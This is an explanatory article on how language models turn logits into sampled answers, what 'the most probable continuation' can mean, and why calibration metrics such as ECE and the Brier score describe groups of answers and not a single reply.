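# Do a language model's single answers carry calibrated confidence, or only the most probable continuation?

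## How a language model produces one answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models. If someone asks a chatbot when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, it gives the correct date, 1859, in a plain sentence. If asked when a small-town railway station opened, it may give a wrong date just as plainly, so the reader cannot tell from the wording which date is correct.

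The model computes probabilities at every step in producing such a flat assertion. People tend to conclude from this either that its answers must carry calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the answers are right, or that an answer is only the most probable string of words. Both arguments depend on how the model gets from the question to the reply, which a reader can follow with a little arithmetic.

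### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The next token must come from this vocabulary, but the number of possible replies is far larger. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens. No computer could score them all and pick the best, so the model produces its reply one token at a time.

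At each step the network turns all the text so far (the user's question, any hidden instructions, whatever part of the reply already exists) into a list of numbers, *h*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, *w*, and a constant, *b*, both of which the model acquired in training. The token's score, or logit, is

z = w · h + b

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, then add the constant. The score is high when the two lists line up. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

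pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

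A token's probability depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own, because all the probabilities share a denominator. That denominator also makes the four probabilities add up to 1, whether the question is about France or an invented country, so their adding up to 1 doesn't show that the model has any information about the subject.

A whole sentence gets its probability from the product rule. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

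P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. It gives "Charles" a probability of 0.9 and then, once "Charles" is in place, gives "Darwin" 0.98. The full name has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Longer text has a much lower probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each. The whole passage has a probability of about 0.000014, even though each word is by far the most likely choice. That figure is the probability of one exact wording, not a 0.0014% chance that the passage is true. A rewording with the same meaning has its own probability.

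### What training rewards

The numbers in the network start out useless and become useful through training on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training program shows the model a stretch of real text, lets it compute probabilities for the next token, and then charges a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For a single position the penalty is

loss = −ln p(the token that actually came next)

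In the textbook's example, the next word in the real text is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, so the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the next word had been "that", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty would have been −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a penalty of zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. The program averages the penalties over many positions and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the average. It always continues from the real text, regardless of what the model would have written.

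Predicting the next token is a narrow objective, but it takes a good deal of information about the world. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". A model can make the last two words probable only if training has left some trace of who wrote the book. The same goes for "The square root of 4 is 2". But training penalises the model for giving low probability to the token that came next in the document, whether or not the document was right. A page with an outdated figure therefore pushes the model towards that figure in the same way that a correct page pushes it towards the correct one.

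### Choosing a token

The network's work at each step ends with a list of probabilities. A separate procedure, known as decoding, picks one token from the list.

The simplest procedure, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token. In the textbook's example it would pick "all" every time. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin report that people mostly do not use the method with large models. The common alternative is to draw a token at random, with each token's chance of being picked equal to the probability the model gave it. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the computer lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. With the four words above, "all" occupies 0 to 0.44 and "the" occupies 0.44 to 0.77, so a random number of 0.60 produces "the",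 although "all" was more probable.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The decoder divides every score by the temperature *T* before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the favourites. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps. Jurafsky and Martin's four words come out like this:

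| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The scores and their ranking are the same in every row. "All" goes from nearly certain to barely more likely than the alternatives, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who treats a token's probability as a measure of confidence therefore has to specify the temperature, and the natural choice is 1, the setting at which the training penalty applied. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, because, although each is improbable, there are so many that together they would turn up often enough to spoil the text.

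At a temperature close to zero, the model in effect picks the most probable next token each time (the greedy choice), so the same prompt should in principle always give the same reply. But small numerical differences can still change the reply, and these depend, for example, on which other users' requests the computer is processing in the same batch. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned users of its earlier models that even a temperature of 0 would not make results fully deterministic.

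Once the decoder has picked a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Keeling and Street illustrate the loop with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" A draw from the first set of probabilities may give "David". The model then processes the question with "David" attached, and a draw from the new set may give "Fincher". From the second step onwards, the model treats "David" as given text, just like the question. If the first draw had given an unlikely name, the model would then have assigned high probability to tokens that continued that name well.

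### Two heights for one mountain

Software can display these probabilities for a real model. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, an article from around January 2025, does so for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Web sources differ on this height. Older sources, including some government websites, put it at 1,622 metres, but a satellite-based survey in 2016 found 1,611 metres.

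In the article's test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct completed the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". After the model had written "1" and a comma, its probabilities for the next token were 75.29% for "611", 23.68% for "622" and 0.13% for "613". Nearly all the probability went to the two published heights, and the correct one was about three times as likely as the other. The model replied with just "1,611m".

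This is an old model. OpenAI was recommending it as a replacement for even older models in July 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its shutdown date as 28 September 2026. The author repeated the test with GPT-4o, a later model, and found probabilities of 99.3% for "611" and 0.7% for "622". Asked 500 times at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres 6 times. At 0.7%, one would expect three or four of the outdated answers, so six is well within the range of chance, and the displayed probabilities described what users would get. A user who received one of those six answers would have seen a wrong height with no sign that it was an improbable answer.

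The author then put a sentence before the question: "There is $1,622 in my bank account." GPT-4o's probabilities changed to 67.9% for "622" and 32.1% for "611", and ChatGPT, running the same model, replied that the mountain was 1,622 metres high and mentioned that this matched the bank balance. The bank balance is no evidence of the mountain's height, so the 99.3% was only the probability of a token after one particular text, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the model's settled confidence in the height. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was not misled by the bank balance, but it gave 1,622 metres when the author asked for a table of the highest point in each Australian state.

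Newer models still sometimes give the old figure. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025, wrote without looking anything up. One of its articles gives the peak's height as 1,611 metres and another, *Mount Bartle Frere*, gives 1,622, both without qualification.

### Base models, post-training and chain of thought

A base model has had only the training described so far, on predicting the next token of existing text, so it continues documents. If the prompt is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or another question, since many documents contain lists of questions. Users get around this by writing a prompt that looks like the start of a question-and-answer page, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" where the answer should go. At a temperature of 1, a base model's probability for a token can be read fairly directly as an estimate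 of how often similar text continues with that token.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In the first, the model trains on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. In the second, people usually compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the training program adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of reply more often. The softmax probabilities still add up to 1 after this second stage, but their meaning changes. A token can now gain probability because raters liked the replies that contained it, and raters may like firm answers. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had already been through this sort of training, as the "instruct" in its name indicates, so we can't safely conclude from the 75% and 24% that three quarters of the relevant web pages had the right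 height.

Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Keeling and Street cite work from 2022 in which prompting models to reason step by step substantially improved their results in arithmetic and logic. Developers have since built the habit into the models. The reasoning consists of tokens like any others, chosen in the same way and fed back in, and this complicates the reading of probabilities. Suppose that in three runs out of four a model reasons its way to 1,611 metres, and in the remaining run to 1,622. By the time it writes the answer, the conclusion is already in the text, and the token that repeats it may have a probability close to 100% in all four runs. The model's chance of answering 1,611 is nevertheless 75%. To get that figure one has to add up over all the possible chains of thought:

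P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer | chain)

There are far too many chains to compute the sum directly, but asking the same question many times gives an estimate. Written reasoning can also reveal that sources conflict. In the mountain article's test, o1, an early OpenAI model with built-in chain of thought, gave 1,622 metres as the official height but added that some sources had 1,611. It had the two figures the wrong way round, but readers could still see that sources disagreed.

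Outsiders can no longer see the token probabilities of several leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities, and any temperature setting, when the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it covers, always does. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* also describes reasoning that is always on, and Claude Fable 5.1's temperature must stay at 1.0, according to the *Claude Fable 5.1* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The model still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step of the reasoning and the reply. The program uses each set of probabilities to choose one token, and the user receives only the chosen text.

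## What "the most probable continuation" means

"The most probable continuation" can mean the most likely next token, the most likely whole string of text, the most likely meaning or the most likely fact in the world. These can all give different answers, even on a very easy question.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though Sydney is larger and more famous. In this invented example the model has only four possible replies:

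| Reply | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All three Canberra replies | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Each reply begins with a different token, and we assume that the rest of the reply then follows with certainty. "Sydney" is therefore both the most probable next token and the most probable string. But the other three replies all mean Canberra, and their probabilities add up to 0.60, so Canberra is the most probable meaning. Grouping replies by meaning gives the answer distribution, which is 0.60 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney. The probability of the top answer, 0.60, is the model's semantic confidence. Canberra would be the capital whatever probabilities the model assigned.

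Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every score, which is equivalent to squaring every probability and then rescaling. The squares are 0.16, 0.1225, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.315, so the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.4 to 0.16/0.315, or about 0.51. The model would give the wrong answer more often because squaring shrinks small probabilities the most, and the support for Canberra is split among three smaller probabilities. People often lower the temperature to make a model more dependable, but at a temperature close to zero this model would answer "Sydney" every time.

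### The likeliest token and the likeliest string

In the Canberra example the most likely token begins the most likely string, but this isn't always so. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that greedy choice can miss a probable word that comes only after a less probable one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and strings of length two. The string "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. (These figures add up to 0.90, but scaling them to total 1 doesn't affect the argument.) The first token is more likely to be *b* (0.50) than *a* (0.40), so greedy choice starts with *b* and produces a string of probability 0.25 instead of "ab", the most likely string.

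A low temperature doesn't solve this. At temperature 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities of the first tokens, giving 0.25 for *b* and 0.16 for *a*, so *b*'s relative lead grows. Squaring the probabilities of whole strings instead gives 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for *b* and 0.40² = 0.16 for *a*, which puts *a* ahead. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two procedures are the same.

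*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable string can be hard even when the next-token probabilities are quick to compute. Chatbots don't attempt it, and a long string drawn at random almost never matches the most probable one. If the most probable word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, as in an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a random draw will pick the most probable word at all of the first 20 steps about once in 8.6 million attempts.

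### When the likeliest string is a bad one

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, carried out the full search for a machine translation system. Each added token lowers a string's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a system that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty string, meaning that the system assigned a higher probability to stopping immediately than to any single German sentence.

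The exact search scored 2.1 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The usual shortcut, beam search, keeps a few promising partial translations (ten in this test) and drops the rest. It scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable string for 57.7% of the sentences. The system worked reasonably well only because its search often missed that string. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the exact search's low score to the model, which they thought had a built-in bias towards short output.

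Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to the search for the most likely string instead. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from systems that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. For sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For less familiar text in Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%. When probability is spread this thinly, the most likely string is barely more probable than the next, and Eikema and Aziz considered it "essentially arbitrary". The empty translation was also rare, appearing about once in 1,000 draws for the sentences where it appeared at all.

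Eikema and Aziz instead drew 30 translations and kept the one that was most similar to the others on average. This scored about as well as beam search overall, and better for languages with little training data. They note that choosing the most likely string is a special case of the same rule, where a translation gets credit only if it matches the reference word for word. That standard suits a question with one short answer, but not translation, because a sentence can have hundreds of good translations.

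Both papers concern small translation systems that are now obsolete. Later work on language models found the same problem and a more general reason for it. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model's most likely string can be useless. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally common junk texts. Each junk text then has a probability of one in ten trillion, far greater than that of any particular good abstract (about 8 × 10⁻³¹). A perfect model would therefore rank the junk texts as most likely, even though sampling from it would produce junk only about once in a trillion replies.

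Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search for the most likely reply to each of 1,000 instructions on LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023. That reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two assistants built on LLaMA-7B. When LLaMA's most likely reply was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. The phrase "the most probable answer" makes most sense for such questions, because the probability is split among few good replies.

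A more probable worked solution seems to be right somewhat more often, at least in small models on problems they can already partly solve. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrote parts of a model's solution and tended to keep the versions to which the model gave more probability. On mathematics problems, this raised the scores of small base models nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that generating several solutions side by side and periodically keeping the most probable ones was enough to get most of the gain from this family of methods. When they trained models to favour probable strings in the mathematically faithful way, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. These results give no reason to want the single most probable solution.

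### Wordings that compete

For short factual answers, the main problem is that different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other, as in the Canberra example. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Surface Form Competition*, using GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. At the time, researchers often gave a model a multiple-choice test by computing the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and taking the highest. One question asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but more common wordings of the same idea, such as "bathtub", take probability from it even though they aren't among the options. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but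 ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:")

A rare phrase has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator, so its rarity largely cancels out and the score reflects how much the question raised the answer's probability. Using this score with the largest GPT-3 model raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a test of elementary science. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the best ending for a passage.

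Competition between wordings can't explain every mistake. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot have changed the choice if the total probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, since adding all of it to the runner-up would not close the gap. In the Canberra example, the gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is 0.05 and the unlisted wordings have a total probability of 0.25, so competition can change the result, and it does. The paper also found that moving more probability onto the listed options did not always improve accuracy.

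This problem matters less to someone chatting with a model, since any wording of the right answer will do, but it matters to anyone who takes a reply's probability as a measure of confidence. A low probability for the top string may mean only that the model has several good ways to word the answer. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) showed this with two small models. In the Canberra example, the correct reply "The capital is Canberra" has a probability of 0.10, which would be a poor guide to the total probability of all the replies that give Canberra as the answer.

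### Voting over repeated answers

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly can approximate the sum over all wordings and chains of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their program asks the same question many times, lets the model write out its reasoning each time, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Each answer appears roughly in proportion to its total probability, so the most common one is an estimate of the most probable meaning.

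With the figures for Canberra, a single draw is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 draws about 75%, and a majority vote over 101 draws about 98%. Wang and colleagues used a majority vote over 40 draws on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% with greedy choice to 74.4%.

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole reply, including the reasoning. Accuracy was only 59.9%, partly because probable replies already turn up more often, so the weights count their probability twice. In the Canberra example, this effectively squares the probabilities, and "Sydney" wins again with 0.51. More refined weights haven't done better with newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared 280 combinations of method, model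 and test, and none beat the plain vote after statistical correction.

Voting works only if a program can tell which answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but two correct computer programs may have almost no lines in common. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, therefore have the model write several chains of thought and then compose one answer, favouring tokens that are probable after all of them. They aim to sharpen the total probability of each answer, not the probability of each complete text. If we treat the three Canberra replies as one answer and square the totals, Canberra gets 0.36 and Sydney 0.16, or 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. Squaring now favours the right answer, though it favoured the wrong one when applied to each reply separately. In tests on small models, the method did best on programming tasks, while on mathematics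 its results were close to those of the ordinary vote.

The question itself may also have several meanings. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, give the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which has a different answer for each game in the series. The answer distribution then mixes two kinds of doubt:

P(answer) = Σ P(reading of the question) × P(answer | reading)

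A model could store the correct setting of every game and still divide its answers among several settings, because the question doesn't identify which game the user means.

A vote finds the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. If the wrong answer, Sydney, had the 0.60 probability, a vote over 101 draws would be wrong about 98% of the time, and a single draw would be more likely to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this effect backfire and reports that, for small models, voting over 64 draws lowered the chance of a right answer on most of a set of hard science questions. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when a model's mistakes resemble each other. Althoubi collected 74,944 replies to five sets of questions from models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question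 were more likely to match with reasoning on.

### Three answers to one coin toss

The most probable meaning in a model's output can be false because people don't write down everything they see. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend (*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, 2025) cite this case in arguing that people want three different things from a model's probabilities and often confuse them.

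Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time (an illustrative figure) and the model has to predict the next toss.

In the first case, the model is imitating text, so it should produce "heads" as often as writers do in that context. This might be 80% of the time, since people who write about coin tosses seem to favor heads. Wagner and Abend call this the completion distribution, which is the target of training on existing text.

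In the second case the user wants the coin's actual chance of landing heads, so the right figure is 0.60, which comes from the event distribution. The completion distribution would match the event distribution only if the training text faithfully reported everything that happened. The user can get this figure more directly by asking for the probability, so that the model writes "60%" as its answer.

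In the third case, the user asks for a prediction and cares only whether it is right. The best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The response distribution therefore puts all its weight on "heads", and the 0.60 can't be recovered from it.

The wording of a prompt alone can change which of the three is appropriate. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model imitating text should produce "are" about as often as writers do. If a user quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" nearly every time, if that is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that several published studies treated a gap between two such figures as a defect in the model when it should have been expected.

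An assistant's answer belongs to the third kind. Someone who asks a chatbot for Australia's capital wants the best single answer, not a sample of what people write, and post-training pushes the model towards giving it. In reinforcement learning the push normally has a limit, because the training program also penalises the model for moving far from its earlier probabilities. The best outcome under both pressures, in a formula that Talwar and colleagues use, is

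new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5, then Canberra's share goes from 0.60 to about 0.92. With β at 0.25 it reaches about 0.99. The result leans heavily towards one answer but still leaves room for an occasional "Sydney", much as GPT-4o gave the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere in 6 of 500 replies. If the reward goes to confident guesses, the same formula makes those more probable too.

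Wagner and Abend describe what an ideal model would do in each case, and they call their own three categories coarse. Their argument shows that a good assistant need not produce an answer as often as that answer is likely to be true. It doesn't rule out that some models do so, which has to be tested by experiment, as researchers have done with base models. But for assistants, the argument does settle what "the most probable continuation" can mean. The reply is sampled token by token from probabilities that post-training has shifted towards the best single response. It usually has the most likely meaning, but it is only sometimes the most likely string. A user who reads "heads" or "Canberra" learns which answer was sampled but not how much more probable it was than the alternatives.

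## What calibration means and whether one answer can have it

Suppose a model replies "Canberra, 70%". Canberra is right, but it is less clear what would make the 70% right. Weather forecasters have long faced the same difficulty. They announce a 30% chance of rain, and the next day it either rains or it doesn't.

Their usual test is calibration. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines it over a long run of forecasts. Take all the days on which the forecaster gave a chance of rain close to 30%, and count how often it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of those days, and if the match also holds at 10%, 60% and every other value the forecaster uses. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

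P(right | confidence = c) = c

for every value *c* that the model uses. Of its answers at 70% confidence, for example, 70% are right.

The test requires only the forecasts and the actual weather, not the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Measuring that probability would require collecting days that were identical in every relevant respect, which Dawid doubted was practical.

### Measuring the gap

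A reliability diagram, which Dawid calls a calibration curve, plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. People can also use the diagram to correct forecasts. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, they can read "30%" as 20%.

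Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 at 0.6, and 30 are right. The answers at 0.9 were right only 80% of the time, so their point lies below the diagonal, while the point for the answers at 0.6 lies exactly on it. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

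ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, or five percentage points.

Real confidence figures take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and treat each bin as a group. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, warn that the result depends on the bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin. If answers at 0.8 confidence are right 60% of the time and an equal number at 0.6 are right 80% of the time, a bin containing both has an average confidence of 0.7 and 70% right answers. Its gap is zero, although every figure in it is off by 20 points.

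Small bins have the opposite fault, because chance alone creates a gap between confidence and the share of right answers. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a confidence of 0.7, the average gap is about 0.01 with a thousand answers in the bin and 0.11 with ten. With one answer it is 0.42, since the share of right answers must be either 0 or 1.

### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. That is better than the 0.05 in the example above, but the forecasts don't help tell good answers from bad ones. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

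Calibration is therefore separate from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes it as the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right answer has higher confidence 38% of the time and equal confidence 48% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, compared with 0.5 for confidence assigned at random.

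Both are separate from accuracy, which is simply the share of right answers. All four invented forecasters in this table get 70 out of 100 questions right:

| Confidence figures | ECE | AUROC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the answers, 0.6 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 on right answers, 0.98 on wrong ones | 0.30 | 1 | 0.288 |
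| 1 on right answers, 0 on wrong ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster who uses 0.99 and 0.98 separates right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who took the 0.98 literally would be badly misled. (The ECE in that row treats each confidence value as its own group.)

### Scores that reward the honest figure

The last column of the table is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better. Unlike the ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability.

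The proof is short. Suppose an answer has probability *q* of being right and the forecaster reports *p*. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability *q* and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the report. The other term is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30.

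Without the squaring, the expected score would be the expected absolute difference, *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which for *q* = 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This falls steadily as *p* rises, so the best policy would be to claim certainty. The cross-entropy loss used in training, −ln *p*, is also a proper scoring rule.

The ECE isn't one, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, and the table shows the consequence. A forecaster could bring the ECE from 0.05 to zero by throwing away the distinction between its better and worse answers and saying 0.7 throughout. The Brier score would get slightly worse, from 0.205 to 0.210. Meteorologists have a way of splitting the score that explains why:

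Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the overall success rate of 70%, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The calibration term is the average squared gap between forecast and success rate, which is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Resolution is the average squared distance of the groups' success rates, 80% and 60%, from the overall 70%, which is 0.01. The total is 0.21 + 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.205, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.21, because distinguishing the two groups lowers the score by more than the miscalibration raises it.

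Researchers who look only at ECE can pick the wrong signal for this reason. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared two signals on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. One was stated confidence, given in words such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", which the researchers converted to probabilities. The other was agreement among ten answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, largely because its figures stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

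### The argument that one answer can't be calibrated

All these measures average over many answers, but a user usually has only one. Brom and Weigang write that calibration "says nothing about any single answer".

1. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers with that confidence are right.
2. "How often" requires a group of answers. In a group of one, the share of right answers is either 0% or 100%.
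3. A confidence of 70% matches neither.
4. So a single answer with a confidence of 70%, or any other figure between 0% and 100%, can't be calibrated.

Total certainty is an exception to the argument. A single answer given with 100% confidence matches its outcome if it is right, but calling it calibrated then means only that it is right.

Premise 2 is hard to fault, and ignoring it leads to odd results. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) discusses a card game in which the player wins three deals out of four. Some researchers had calculated the margin of error for the player's success rate as 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals and 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the success rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, and Dawid argues that no such interval usefully describes it.

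Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute premise 1, perhaps by arguing that 70% is correct if this particular answer has a 70% probability of being right, regardless of other answers. It is hard to say what such an individual probability could be. Australia's capital is already settled, so if the probability is a feature of the world, it is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney".

Asking the model the same question again doesn't produce an individual probability either. GPT-4o gave the height of Mount Bartle Frere as 1,611 metres in 494 of 500 replies. That frequency, 98.8%, describes how likely the model is to give that answer. The answer was right every time the model gave it, not 98.8% of the time, and the other 6 replies were all wrong. To find out how often answers with 98.8% agreement are right, we need other questions, and then we have to decide which ones.

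### Easy questions that are also hard

Suppose a model answered 1,000 geography questions, each with 90% confidence, and got 900 right. A recent survey had revised the figures that 100 of the questions asked for, such as heights, areas and populations, and the model got only 50 of those right. It got 850 of the other 900 right, or about 94%. Now suppose the model gives the height of Mount Bartle Frere, another revised figure, with 90% confidence. The answer's chance of being right is 90% if we group it with all the geography questions, but 50% if we group it only with those about revised figures.

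Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. Choosing the narrowest class may not help, because a class defined by everything we know about the question (an Australian mountain in Queensland, resurveyed in 2016) may contain only that question.

Dawid gives an example in which neither class is narrower than the other. A student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both estimates are defensible, and they will usually differ. We face the same choice with a language model's answer, where we could use how often this model is wrong on other questions, or how often other models are wrong on this question.

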